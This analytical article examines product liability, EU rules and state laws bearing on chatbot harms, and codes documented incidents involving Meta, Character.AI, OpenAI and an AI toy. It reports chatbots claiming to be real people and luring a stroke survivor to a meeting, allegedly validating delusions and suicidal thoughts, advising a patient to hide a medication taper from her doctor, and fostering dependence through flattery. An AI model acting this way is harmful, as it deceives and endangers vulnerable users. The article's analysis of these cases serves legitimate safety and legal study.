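*When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that, under the Restatement's official comments, a manufacturer can be liable for "foreseeable product misuse, alteration, and modification". Misuse bears on whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. It can also reduce the damages if the user was partly to blame. A person who unwisely followed a chatbot's advice might therefore win a case but receive, for example, half the damages.

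The comments do not require sellers to guard against every conceivable use and abuse. In engineering terms, the law covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and leaves out most abnormal use. Ordinary human error is usually foreseeable. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case about a milling machine whose maker, Ingersoll-Rand, blamed the owner for poor maintenance and faulty operation. The court found that a jury could reasonably have expected the company to anticipate human error and protect against it. For AI developers, a comparable error is a user misreading a written answer, which is at least as predictable as mishandling a large machine.

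A maker generally has no duty to warn of dangers that are obvious to foreseeable users. In a design-defect claim, obviousness is only one consideration, so a court may still find that the maker should have chosen a safer design. The danger of touching a coin to the live prongs of a plug is obvious to most adults but not to every child. Many of a chatbot's dangers aren't obvious to anyone who needs its help, because a wrong dose looks like a right one. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't show the user which answers are wrong.

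Courts have considered whether makers of cigarette lighters, a product meant for adults, are liable when children use them. In *Griggs v. BIC* (1992), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law rejected a strict liability claim because children were not the lighter's intended users. But it let a negligence claim go ahead because a maker could foresee children playing with lighters. Ohio's Supreme Court went further in *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword* (1998), holding that a lighter's design could be defective because it was not child-resistant.

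Federal regulators had by then stopped waiting for such cases. Since 1994 the Consumer Product Safety Commission has required disposable lighters to be made so that at least 85% of a test panel of young children cannot operate them. A lighter can meet this standard without detecting anyone's age. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable pass mark for harms to its users.

### The EU's definition and where it applies

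The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". This definition is close to the ISO/IEC one and can cover innocent mistakes as well as deliberate abuse.

The definition matters most for high-risk AI systems. Their providers, usually the developers, must manage risk throughout a system's life and assess it under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also consider whether the system, "in view of its intended purpose", is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. If children were known to use an adults-only product, their use would be foreseeable misuse, so its intended purpose would be a weak argument for giving them little thought.

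Most general-purpose chatbots fall outside these duties. A system usually becomes high-risk because of its intended purpose, such as grading pupils, triaging emergency patients or screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. A chatbot offered for general conversation doesn't become high-risk when a user asks it about chest pain.

The high-risk duties haven't started to apply either. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, and the new deadlines listed by Leaseurope run into 2028. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 didn't change, and neither did the start of full enforcement by the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

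| EU rule | Applies from | Reach over a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Covered |
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; full enforcement a year later | Covers the underlying model; only the most capable models have systemic-risk duties |
| AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covered, unless it is obvious |
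| AI Act: risk management for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 if stand-alone; 2 August 2028 if part of a regulated product | Only with a high-risk purpose |
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | Clearer for a physical device than for an online service |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Covered, because software is a product |

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies to every AI system and covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A system breaches the ban if it exploits such a vulnerability with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Since the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the developer intended the distortion. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025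 give the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges for digital rewards. One badly chosen web page, as in Alexa's case, would be hard to describe as exploitation.

The disclosure duty protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a human. It does not apply where it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. The most confused users do not fit that description. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) softens this standard by calling for attention to age and disability where a system is meant to interact with people who are vulnerable for those reasons.

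### Two broader EU product laws

The General Product Safety Regulation is closer to ordinary hazard analysis. A consumer product must be safe under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", and its maker must analyse the risks before selling it. The analysis must consider children, older people and people with disabilities, as well as any learning or predictive functions the product has. A smart speaker is plainly a product under this law. It is less clear whether a chatbot that exists only online is one, because the regulation defines a product as an "item".

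The new Product Liability Directive removes much of that doubt for injured people seeking compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, even when a company supplies it over the internet. A product is defective if, given its reasonably foreseeable use, it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and mentions "the foreseeable behaviour of certain user groups such as children".

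The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which matters when a chatbot worsens a user's illness without causing physical injury. American law can be narrower. A guide for generative AI companies on Mondaq describes *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against a gambling company because product liability there required physical injury.

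If a claimant shows that a company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, the directive requires courts to presume that the product was defective. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can contest either presumption, but a developer whose files contain no analysis of children's use would have little evidence to do so.

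### Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an influential ruling on chatbots. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company, its founders and Google, which had business ties with it, asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. A judge considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it could support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that the app caused the death.

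Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from the "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained that the app lacked age checks, ways to report problems and a setting to exclude indecent content, and that its characters were programmed with human mannerisms. These are hazards for ordinary users. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

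The judge also found that the complaint sufficiently alleged a duty of care. Under Florida law, this duty arises when someone's activity creates a foreseeable general risk to others and that person can control the risk. She wrote that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. According to the complaint, Google employees had warned about user confusion before Character.AI existed. Among their concerns about an earlier chatbot that the founders had built at Google was that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text".

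Conway also allowed the claims about warnings and deceptive practices to proceed. The deception claim rested partly on characters that insisted they were real people or posed as licensed therapists. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She left the constitutional question open because she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

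No higher court reviewed these conclusions. Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, as National Law Review notes, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as confirming that courts are extending their design-focused treatment of social media to stand-alone AI systems. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope". Both may be right, since other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning but are not bound by it.

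OpenAI has argued the opposite in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which the gunman allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing in part that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product". This position has a reasonable basis. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models.

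A company may still face a negligence claim if the law doesn't treat its service as a product. In 2023 a California state judge ruled that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, but let young users' negligence claims continue. Negligence also depends on foreseeable harm, so a developer would still have to consider the same users as under product liability.

The objection about speech is stronger when the harm comes from the content of an answer. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that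 software which fails to give its intended result might be treated the same way as charts.

A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom resembles both the book and the chart. Its answer is words, but the developer's software composed them for one user in response to one question, and the developer can test how often it errs. A claim about missing age checks avoids this difficulty because the plaintiff isn't asking the court to hold the developer liable for an idea. So in the United States, developers are more exposed to liability for features than for wrong facts. The EU directive could lead to a similar dispute because its preamble says that information isn't a product.

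### Whether terms of use shift responsibility

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. In its formal answer, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed any harm, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT directed him to support resources more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. The company also argued that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT. The family disputes OpenAI's account and accuses the company of releasing the model despite known concerns. Both accounts are the parties' arguments, not court findings.

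OpenAI's list combines several different defences. A use is "unauthorized" if it breaks the company's terms, but "unforeseeable" only if the company could not have been expected to plan for it. Users can break rules in predictable ways, and a rule against some behaviour is evidence that the company thought of it. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 had already listed advice or encouragement for self-harm among the harmful content a model could produce. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that the general type of harm was unforeseeable, though it might still show that the particular chain of events was.

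OpenAI has a better argument about deliberate circumvention. If a user rewords a request until the safeguards fail, a jury may assign some blame to the user, and a developer can't block every disguised request. But people in distress often hide their intentions, and a teenager who says a question is for a story may be using the most common pretext. A developer could foresee that pretext without knowing anything about the teenager.

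The terms provide limited protection against personal injury claims. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI also invoked a clause limiting its liability. Under section 18 of the Restatement, sellers of new products can't use disclaimers or waivers to defeat otherwise valid product liability claims for harm to people. The EU directive likewise forbids excluding or limiting liability to the injured person by contract. Minors can also generally disown their contracts. Garcia did so on her son's behalf, and Conway allowed a related claim over the son's subscription fees and data to proceed.

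Terms of use can still help to establish the intended use, support an argument about the user's share of the blame and, in the EU, help to show that a chatbot has no high-risk purpose. But developers can't safely leave prohibited uses out of a hazard analysis. A minimum age of 13, for example, doesn't guarantee that every user is at least 13. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in that state.

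### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO in June 2026. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims of negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, along with violations of the state's consumer protection law. That law permits penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The Florida Attorney General also criticises the terms of use as "take-it-or-leave-it" and says children have no realistic chance to negotiate them.

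In September, Florida asked for an emergency order against OpenAI. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes this as a request to halt ChatGPT's development, based on the state's allegation that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide or violence. The states also say that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make people dependent on its products. They want financial penalties and court-ordered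 safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards with experts' help. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying "no system can be perfect". That is true, but the main charge is about what OpenAI told the public, and a company can describe an imperfect product accurately.

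A consumer protection case can succeed where a product claim would fail, because the state need not propose an alternative design. Under Florida's law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that person's detriment. The Federal Trade Commission, whose interpretations carry weight under that law, judges marketing aimed at a particular group, such as teenagers, from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group.

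Private suits are further along in some courts, but mostly on procedure. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling. Two months later a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he found that parallel state cases wouldn't resolve all the claims. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT was a product, was defective or had caused the deaths.

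### What California and New York require of companion chatbots

Two states have passed laws setting specific duties for companion chatbots, so that people need not wait for a court to decide what was foreseeable. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

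California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year on crisis referrals. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

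California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs across many interactions, so it may include general-purpose assistants as well as dedicated companion apps. It excludes simple voice-assistant speakers that don't sustain a relationship, probably including the Alexa of 2021. The protections for minors depend on whether the operator knows the user is a minor, so they may not apply to a teenager whom an age-prediction system mistakes for an adult.

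Both laws deal directly with users in crisis and users who forget that they are talking to a machine. But they set no minimum standard for the quality of a chatbot's replies and don't require developers to test those replies for wrong doses or dangerous dares, so a developer could comply with both and still have a poor hazard analysis.

### Foresight and hindsight

Developers can fairly object that almost any accident looks predictable afterwards, and jurors in a chatbot case always know that someone was hurt. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight in a 1995 experiment about whether a city should take a precaution against floods. About a quarter of the participants who judged the risk beforehand thought the city should take the precaution. More than half of those who knew a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking it.

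The law reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The Restatement refers to risks that were foreseeable when the product was sold. The EU directive lets a company argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict that defence. Earlier complaints, the developer's own test results and employees' warnings are the best evidence, because the people who wrote them didn't know an accident would follow. In *Garcia*, the concerns inside Google would have been much more persuasive than a statement from an expert hired after the death.

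How specific the prediction has to be also matters. In one of the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argued that it "could not have known what the shooter planned", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is a serious answer to a claim that the company should have warned someone about a particular man, but a much weaker answer to a claim about design. Just as a lighter company didn't need to know which child would find a lighter, a chatbot developer doesn't need to know which user will mistake a guess for a diagnosis.

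Each reported incident makes it harder for a developer to argue that a misuse was unforeseeable. The first time a chatbot reads out a dangerous dare, its maker might be able to say that nobody had thought of it, but the maker of another home assistant would struggle to say so after the 2021 reports that Alexa had done this.

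## Building a case file from documented chatbot harms

After a chatbot incident, a developer may have a news story, a lawsuit and perhaps part of a chat log. These are hard to compare as they stand, because a reporter tells a life story and a lawyer argues a case, and neither sets out to describe a hazard. An analyst can make them comparable by copying each incident into the same six fields:

- The user: age, health and circumstances, and whether the chatbot could have known about them. A diagnosis that the user typed into the conversation differs from one that only the family knew.
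- The belief: what the user took the system to be, and what else they believed because of its answers.
- The system's behaviour: its words and actions, in plain terms. A tester can check for "gave a street address" but not for "manipulated him".
- The harm, even if the entry is "none". Near misses belong in the file too.
- What the developer already knew, with dates. A company's admission in May says little about what it knew in March.
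- The evidence, with separate grades for what the system said, for the harm, and for the link between them. A full log, an official record or a repeatable test is strong evidence. Excerpts are partial evidence, and an account from only one party is one-sided.

The separate grades matter because many lawsuits involve a confirmed death whose cause is uncertain. Allegations stay labeled as allegations throughout the file, with the company's reply next to them.

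### Thongbue Wongbandue, a complete entry

Horwitz (2025) reported this case for Reuters, with the family's help, in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. In March 2025 he was messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created, on Facebook Messenger.

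Wongbandue came to believe that Billie was a woman in New York, but he had doubts and repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" He had told it about his stroke and his confusion. The chatbot had confessed romantic feelings and proposed a meeting, though he had never asked for romantic role-play, and it gave him a street address and a door code.

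His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. His wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. He set off for the train after dark, fell near a car park, and died after three days on life support. The death certificate gave neck injuries as the cause.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it lets chatbots claim to be real people. The chat opened with a notice that AI generates the messages, and "AI" was written in small type under Billie's name. But the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, appeared next to the profile picture.

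The best evidence for the fifth field is Meta's internal chatbot rules, which did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing a meeting. The rules don't prove that anyone at Meta had thought of a man like Wongbandue. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found Billie still suggesting dates and insisting that it was real. His family knew by then that such a conversation could lead to a death, but it is unclear what Meta knew.

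The evidence for what the chatbot said is strong, since Reuters had the full transcript, and so is the evidence for the harm. A causal link between the two is likely because Wongbandue would have had no reason to hurry to the station without the chatbot's invitation, though his fall was an accident.

The analyst then has to state the hazard at a useful level of generality, such as "A chatbot tells a user that it is a real person and invites them to meet it." This wording covers future personas as well as harms that Wongbandue escaped, such as the robbery his wife had feared. "Big sis Billie" is too narrow, because Meta could delete the persona and keep the behaviour. "Chatbots endanger old people" is too broad to show a designer what to change.

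### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

The two best-known cases of teenagers are harder to code, because most of what the public knows comes from lawsuits.

Sewell Setzer was 14 and lived in Florida. In ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, his mother, Megan Garcia, describes him as a typical boy who loved sports and did well in school. In 2023 he quit the basketball team, his grades dropped and he began locking himself in his room. The family found him a tutor and a therapist. Garcia says she discovered his relationship with "Dany", a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, only after he died by suicide in February 2024.

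That October, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024) filed a complaint on Garcia's behalf. According to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, it alleges that Setzer grew isolated over months of highly sexualised conversations and openly discussed his suicidal thoughts with the chatbot. The Tech Justice Law Project says the app failed to activate meaningful safeguards and the character kept returning to the subject of suicide. The character also allegedly urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding "other women", and told him to "come home" shortly before his death.

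Character.AI declined to discuss the suit with Reuters, but said that it prominently tells users its characters aren't real people and that it has safeguards for children. The disclaimer is more relevant to Wongbandue's mistake than to Setzer's situation, because a boy can know that a character is software and still depend on it. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that the company had built its chatbots to hook children through human-like mannerisms, constant validation of their feelings, long conversations and memory. None of these requires the child to believe that the character is a real person. Setzer's belief should therefore be recorded as "unknown". The parties settled, so no court has established the facts.

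Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents' complaint says that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his loved ones when he spoke of his mental health. Fortune (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them. If this is true, the "already knew" field should be filled in carefully, because software may have flagged the danger without any employee hearing of it.

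OpenAI's answer to the court, quoted by Claims Journal (2025), denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. OpenAI's evidence that he was already at risk is what he told the chatbot, including that he had recurring suicidal thoughts. This weakens the claim that ChatGPT caused his distress, but it also means he had plainly told the chatbot that he was vulnerable.

OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help is hard to interpret without the total number of messages, because a hundred referrals among 200 messages would be a very different record from a hundred among 20,000. The replies between the referrals matter as well. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and says the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part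 of them sealed. The grade for what ChatGPT said to Raine is "partial" until outsiders have studied the whole record.

### Three complaints from 2026

*OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes a complaint against OpenAI by Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder. Lines had begun by asking ChatGPT about weightlifting and nutrition, and the complaint says he told it about his diagnosis and medication. During a manic episode in 2025, the chatbot allegedly encouraged his delusion that he was Jesus Christ and at times posed as God. When he called for help, it allegedly didn't give him a crisis line or suggest a doctor. Lines attempted suicide, and paramedics found him unconscious and revived him.

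The complaint also says that OpenAI's internal research had flagged the risk of worsening loneliness and isolation, and it quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published that statement in spring 2025, after the faulty update that April, so it shows prior knowledge only for later conversations.

Bowen Wan, an engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. She was losing her job and feared that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another, so she asked ChatGPT how to reduce her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule to take her off it in about 25 days, then sped it up. It allegedly called her seizures and other symptoms part of recovery and, at one point, advised her not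 to tell her doctor about the plan. She died on 12 February 2026, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Wan's case has better evidence than most because New York Times reporters examined her logs. They found at least 158 occasions on which she raised worries about the reduction. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it didn't. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), which carries the New York Times report, adds that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, so 158 messages would be about a tenth of one week's total. A monitor that averaged over all her chats might have missed warning signs that someone looking for them could have found.

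OpenAI could have foreseen this general kind of request. In May 2025 it had published HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 health conversations, and that August doctors had described a case of bromide poisoning after a man consulted ChatGPT about his diet.

Mathias Habib was 15 and lived in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family with the Social Media Victims Law Center, says he had no history of mental health problems. Over three months, ChatGPT allegedly led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count is consistent with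 the family's account but also with a good philosophy lesson, so judging the claim requires reading ChatGPT's replies.

Before any of these three complaints was filed, OpenAI gave a general response to such suits in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances, which is a fair point about any complaint.

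### A toy that hurt nobody

In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, which included tests of AI toys. One of the toys was Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adult testers asked it the kinds of questions a child might ask. Kumma told them where to find knives and matches in a home and how to light a match, though it also said that matches were for grown-ups. In longer sessions, it discussed sexual practices in detail after a tester brought up the subject.

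FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety review, then put the bear back on sale within weeks, saying it had strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules. The case involves two developers, so the "already knew" field needs an entry for each. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, but its model was inside a toy for much younger children. FoloToy knew who its customers were and could have run the same test before selling the bear.

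The entry for the toy Kumma is one of the most useful in the case file. It records no harm, so an analyst can study the failure without having to determine what caused a death. The evidence of what the toy said is also strong, because other people could ask it the same questions.

### What the cases share

| Case | Vulnerability, and whether the user mentioned it | Opening subject | Length of contact | Evidence: words / harm / link |
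|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wongbandue, Meta | Effects of a stroke; mentioned | The single letter "T" | About 1,000 words | Strong / strong / likely |
| Setzer, Character.AI | Aged 14, suicidal thoughts; allegedly mentioned | Role-play with a fictional character | Months | Partial / strong / disputed |
| Raine, OpenAI | Aged 16, earlier suicidal thoughts; mentioned | Schoolwork | Months | Partial / strong / disputed |
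| Lines, OpenAI | Bipolar disorder; allegedly mentioned | Weightlifting and nutrition | Many chats | One-sided / one-sided / disputed |
| Wan, OpenAI | Severe epilepsy; mentioned | Many everyday subjects, later a lower dose | Over 1,500 messages a week | Strong / strong / uncertain |
| Habib, OpenAI | Aged 15, no known illness | Allegedly philosophy | Three months | One-sided / strong / disputed |
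| Kumma, FoloToy and OpenAI | Product for young children; adult testers | A child's questions | Sessions of minutes to an hour | Strong / none / none |

Prolonged contact with the chatbot is the most common pattern. It gives users time to become reliant on the chatbot, and it may also weaken the safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows, and Kumma's testers saw something similar. But Wongbandue's whole exchange was shorter than many news articles, so a developer that tested only very long conversations would have missed the case in the table with the clearest link to a death.

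In another pattern, the chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. Lines's complaint alleges this most directly, and the reassurance that Wan allegedly received about her symptoms is another example. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). Wongbandue, by contrast, doubted that Billie was real, and the chatbot talked him out of his doubt. Training a model to flatter people less would help with agreement, but developers need a separate rule to stop it from inventing false beliefs.

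Apparent personhood can affect users in at least two ways. They may mistake a chatbot for a person, or they may become attached to it without making that mistake. Wongbandue mistook software for a woman, and a truthful answer to his question might have kept him at home, as his daughter argued. Setzer's attachment may not have depended on such a mistake. Mariah Hill's case, described in another complaint filed by Tech Justice Law in October 2026, falls somewhere between the two because she wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. The analyst should record mistake and attachment separately, because a label saying "AI" addresses only the mistake.

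The conversations began with subjects that look harmless. Nobody could screen out a stray letter or a question about nutrition, and even Wan's request to lower a dose is one patients sensibly make to doctors every day. The danger came from who was asking, or from later turns in the conversation.

Five of the six real users in the table had told the chatbot what made them vulnerable, or allegedly had, which complicates the usual excuse that chatbots can't see who is typing. Such cases are probably overrepresented among lawsuits, because a log with a clear disclosure makes a stronger complaint. Even so, the problem in these five cases was more how the system handled what it was told than a lack of information.

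### Whether most harm is unintentional

Seven chosen cases can't show how much chatbot harm comes from people without hostile aims. Incident databases seem better suited to estimating this because they collect many reports of AI failures, but the estimates depend heavily on definitions.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Neither definition includes the user's intent, so someone has to judge it afterwards.

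The OECD's two entries on Wongbandue show how unstable such a judgement can be. *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) attributes the death to a chatbot that misled him. *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026), added because of the prize, covers the same death along with other harms and uses the phrase "risks from AI system misuse". Software wrote both summaries, and the OECD warns that they don't represent its official views. Anyone counting entries would count one death as two incidents, and might classify the second as deliberate abuse.

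How many of the seven cases in the table count as unintentional depends on the definition of "intentional". If it means intending to harm another person, all seven are unintentional. If it also includes intending to harm oneself, Setzer, Raine, Lines and Habib count as intentional, leaving three. If it means deliberately getting round safeguards, OpenAI alleges this only of Raine, leaving six. The first definition is the most useful for hazard analysis, since a person in a suicidal crisis is someone to protect. A database that counts self-harm as intentional will make ordinary users look like a smaller part of the problem.

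Published counts reflect similar choices. Stanley and Lettie sorted their chatbot incidents by type of problem and didn't code each user's aim. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024) coded intent for 777 risks collected from 43 earlier classifications. It found 37% described as unintentional and 35% as intentional, with the rest unclear. But these are risks that experts described, and some may never have hurt anyone.

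User reports depend less than news stories on what the media choose to cover. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025, and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used a language model to sort the complaints into seven categories from the US standards agency NIST, such as safety, privacy and fairness. The most common category was "valid and reliable", which covers complaints that a chatbot failed to work correctly. The model's labels matched those of human coders on 87% of a sample of 200, so roughly one label in eight may be wrong.

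The result suggests that ordinary failures bother users more than attacks do, but it is based on complaints, and most complaints about wrong answers involve no injury. Users also don't complain about wrong answers they still believe. Li and colleagues required every complaint to fit one of the seven categories, but none covers emotional dependence, and a wrong medicine dose could fall under either reliability or safety. Their sample also came largely from forums about AI, where few young children or people with dementia are likely to post.

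None of these sources gives a reliable percentage for unintentional harm. They do support the weaker conclusion that, under every definition here, failures without a hostile user are too common for a developer to treat as an afterthought to its work on attackers.

### Cases that never reach the file

Publicity determines which cases enter the file. Wongbandue's family found his chats when they opened his phone the day after his fall, and they gave them to Reuters. If he had lived alone or deleted the messages, the record would show only that an old man fell on his way to a station. Errors with mild effects are even less likely to appear, since someone who takes a slightly wrong dose and feels ill for a day may never suspect the chatbot.

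Lawyers also select what enters the record. The same two organisations represent the plaintiffs in three of the table's five lawsuits (Setzer, Lines and Habib). All three complaints emphasise design features that keep users talking, and some of that similarity may come from the drafting. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the eight state suits of October 2026, which share the same counsel, so those suits are not eight independent observations of the same hazard.

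The number of cases against a company is also a poor measure of how dangerous its chatbot is. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so OpenAI would probably face more suits than a small companion app even if its chatbot were much safer per conversation.

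Prior illness makes causes hard to establish. Roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly from the condition each year, including some who take their medicine faithfully. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk, so reducing her medication plausibly contributed to Wan's death, but nobody can say with certainty that she would otherwise have lived. Setzer's withdrawal could have been an effect of using the chatbot, a reason he turned to it, or both. Habib's lawyers present his case as free of this problem, though a teenager can hide an illness from his family.

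A developer can rewrite a dangerous reply without deciding, as a court must, how much responsibility the company bears for a death. If a chatbot reassures a user with epilepsy about new seizures while she reduces her medicine, the reply is dangerous whether or not it caused her death.

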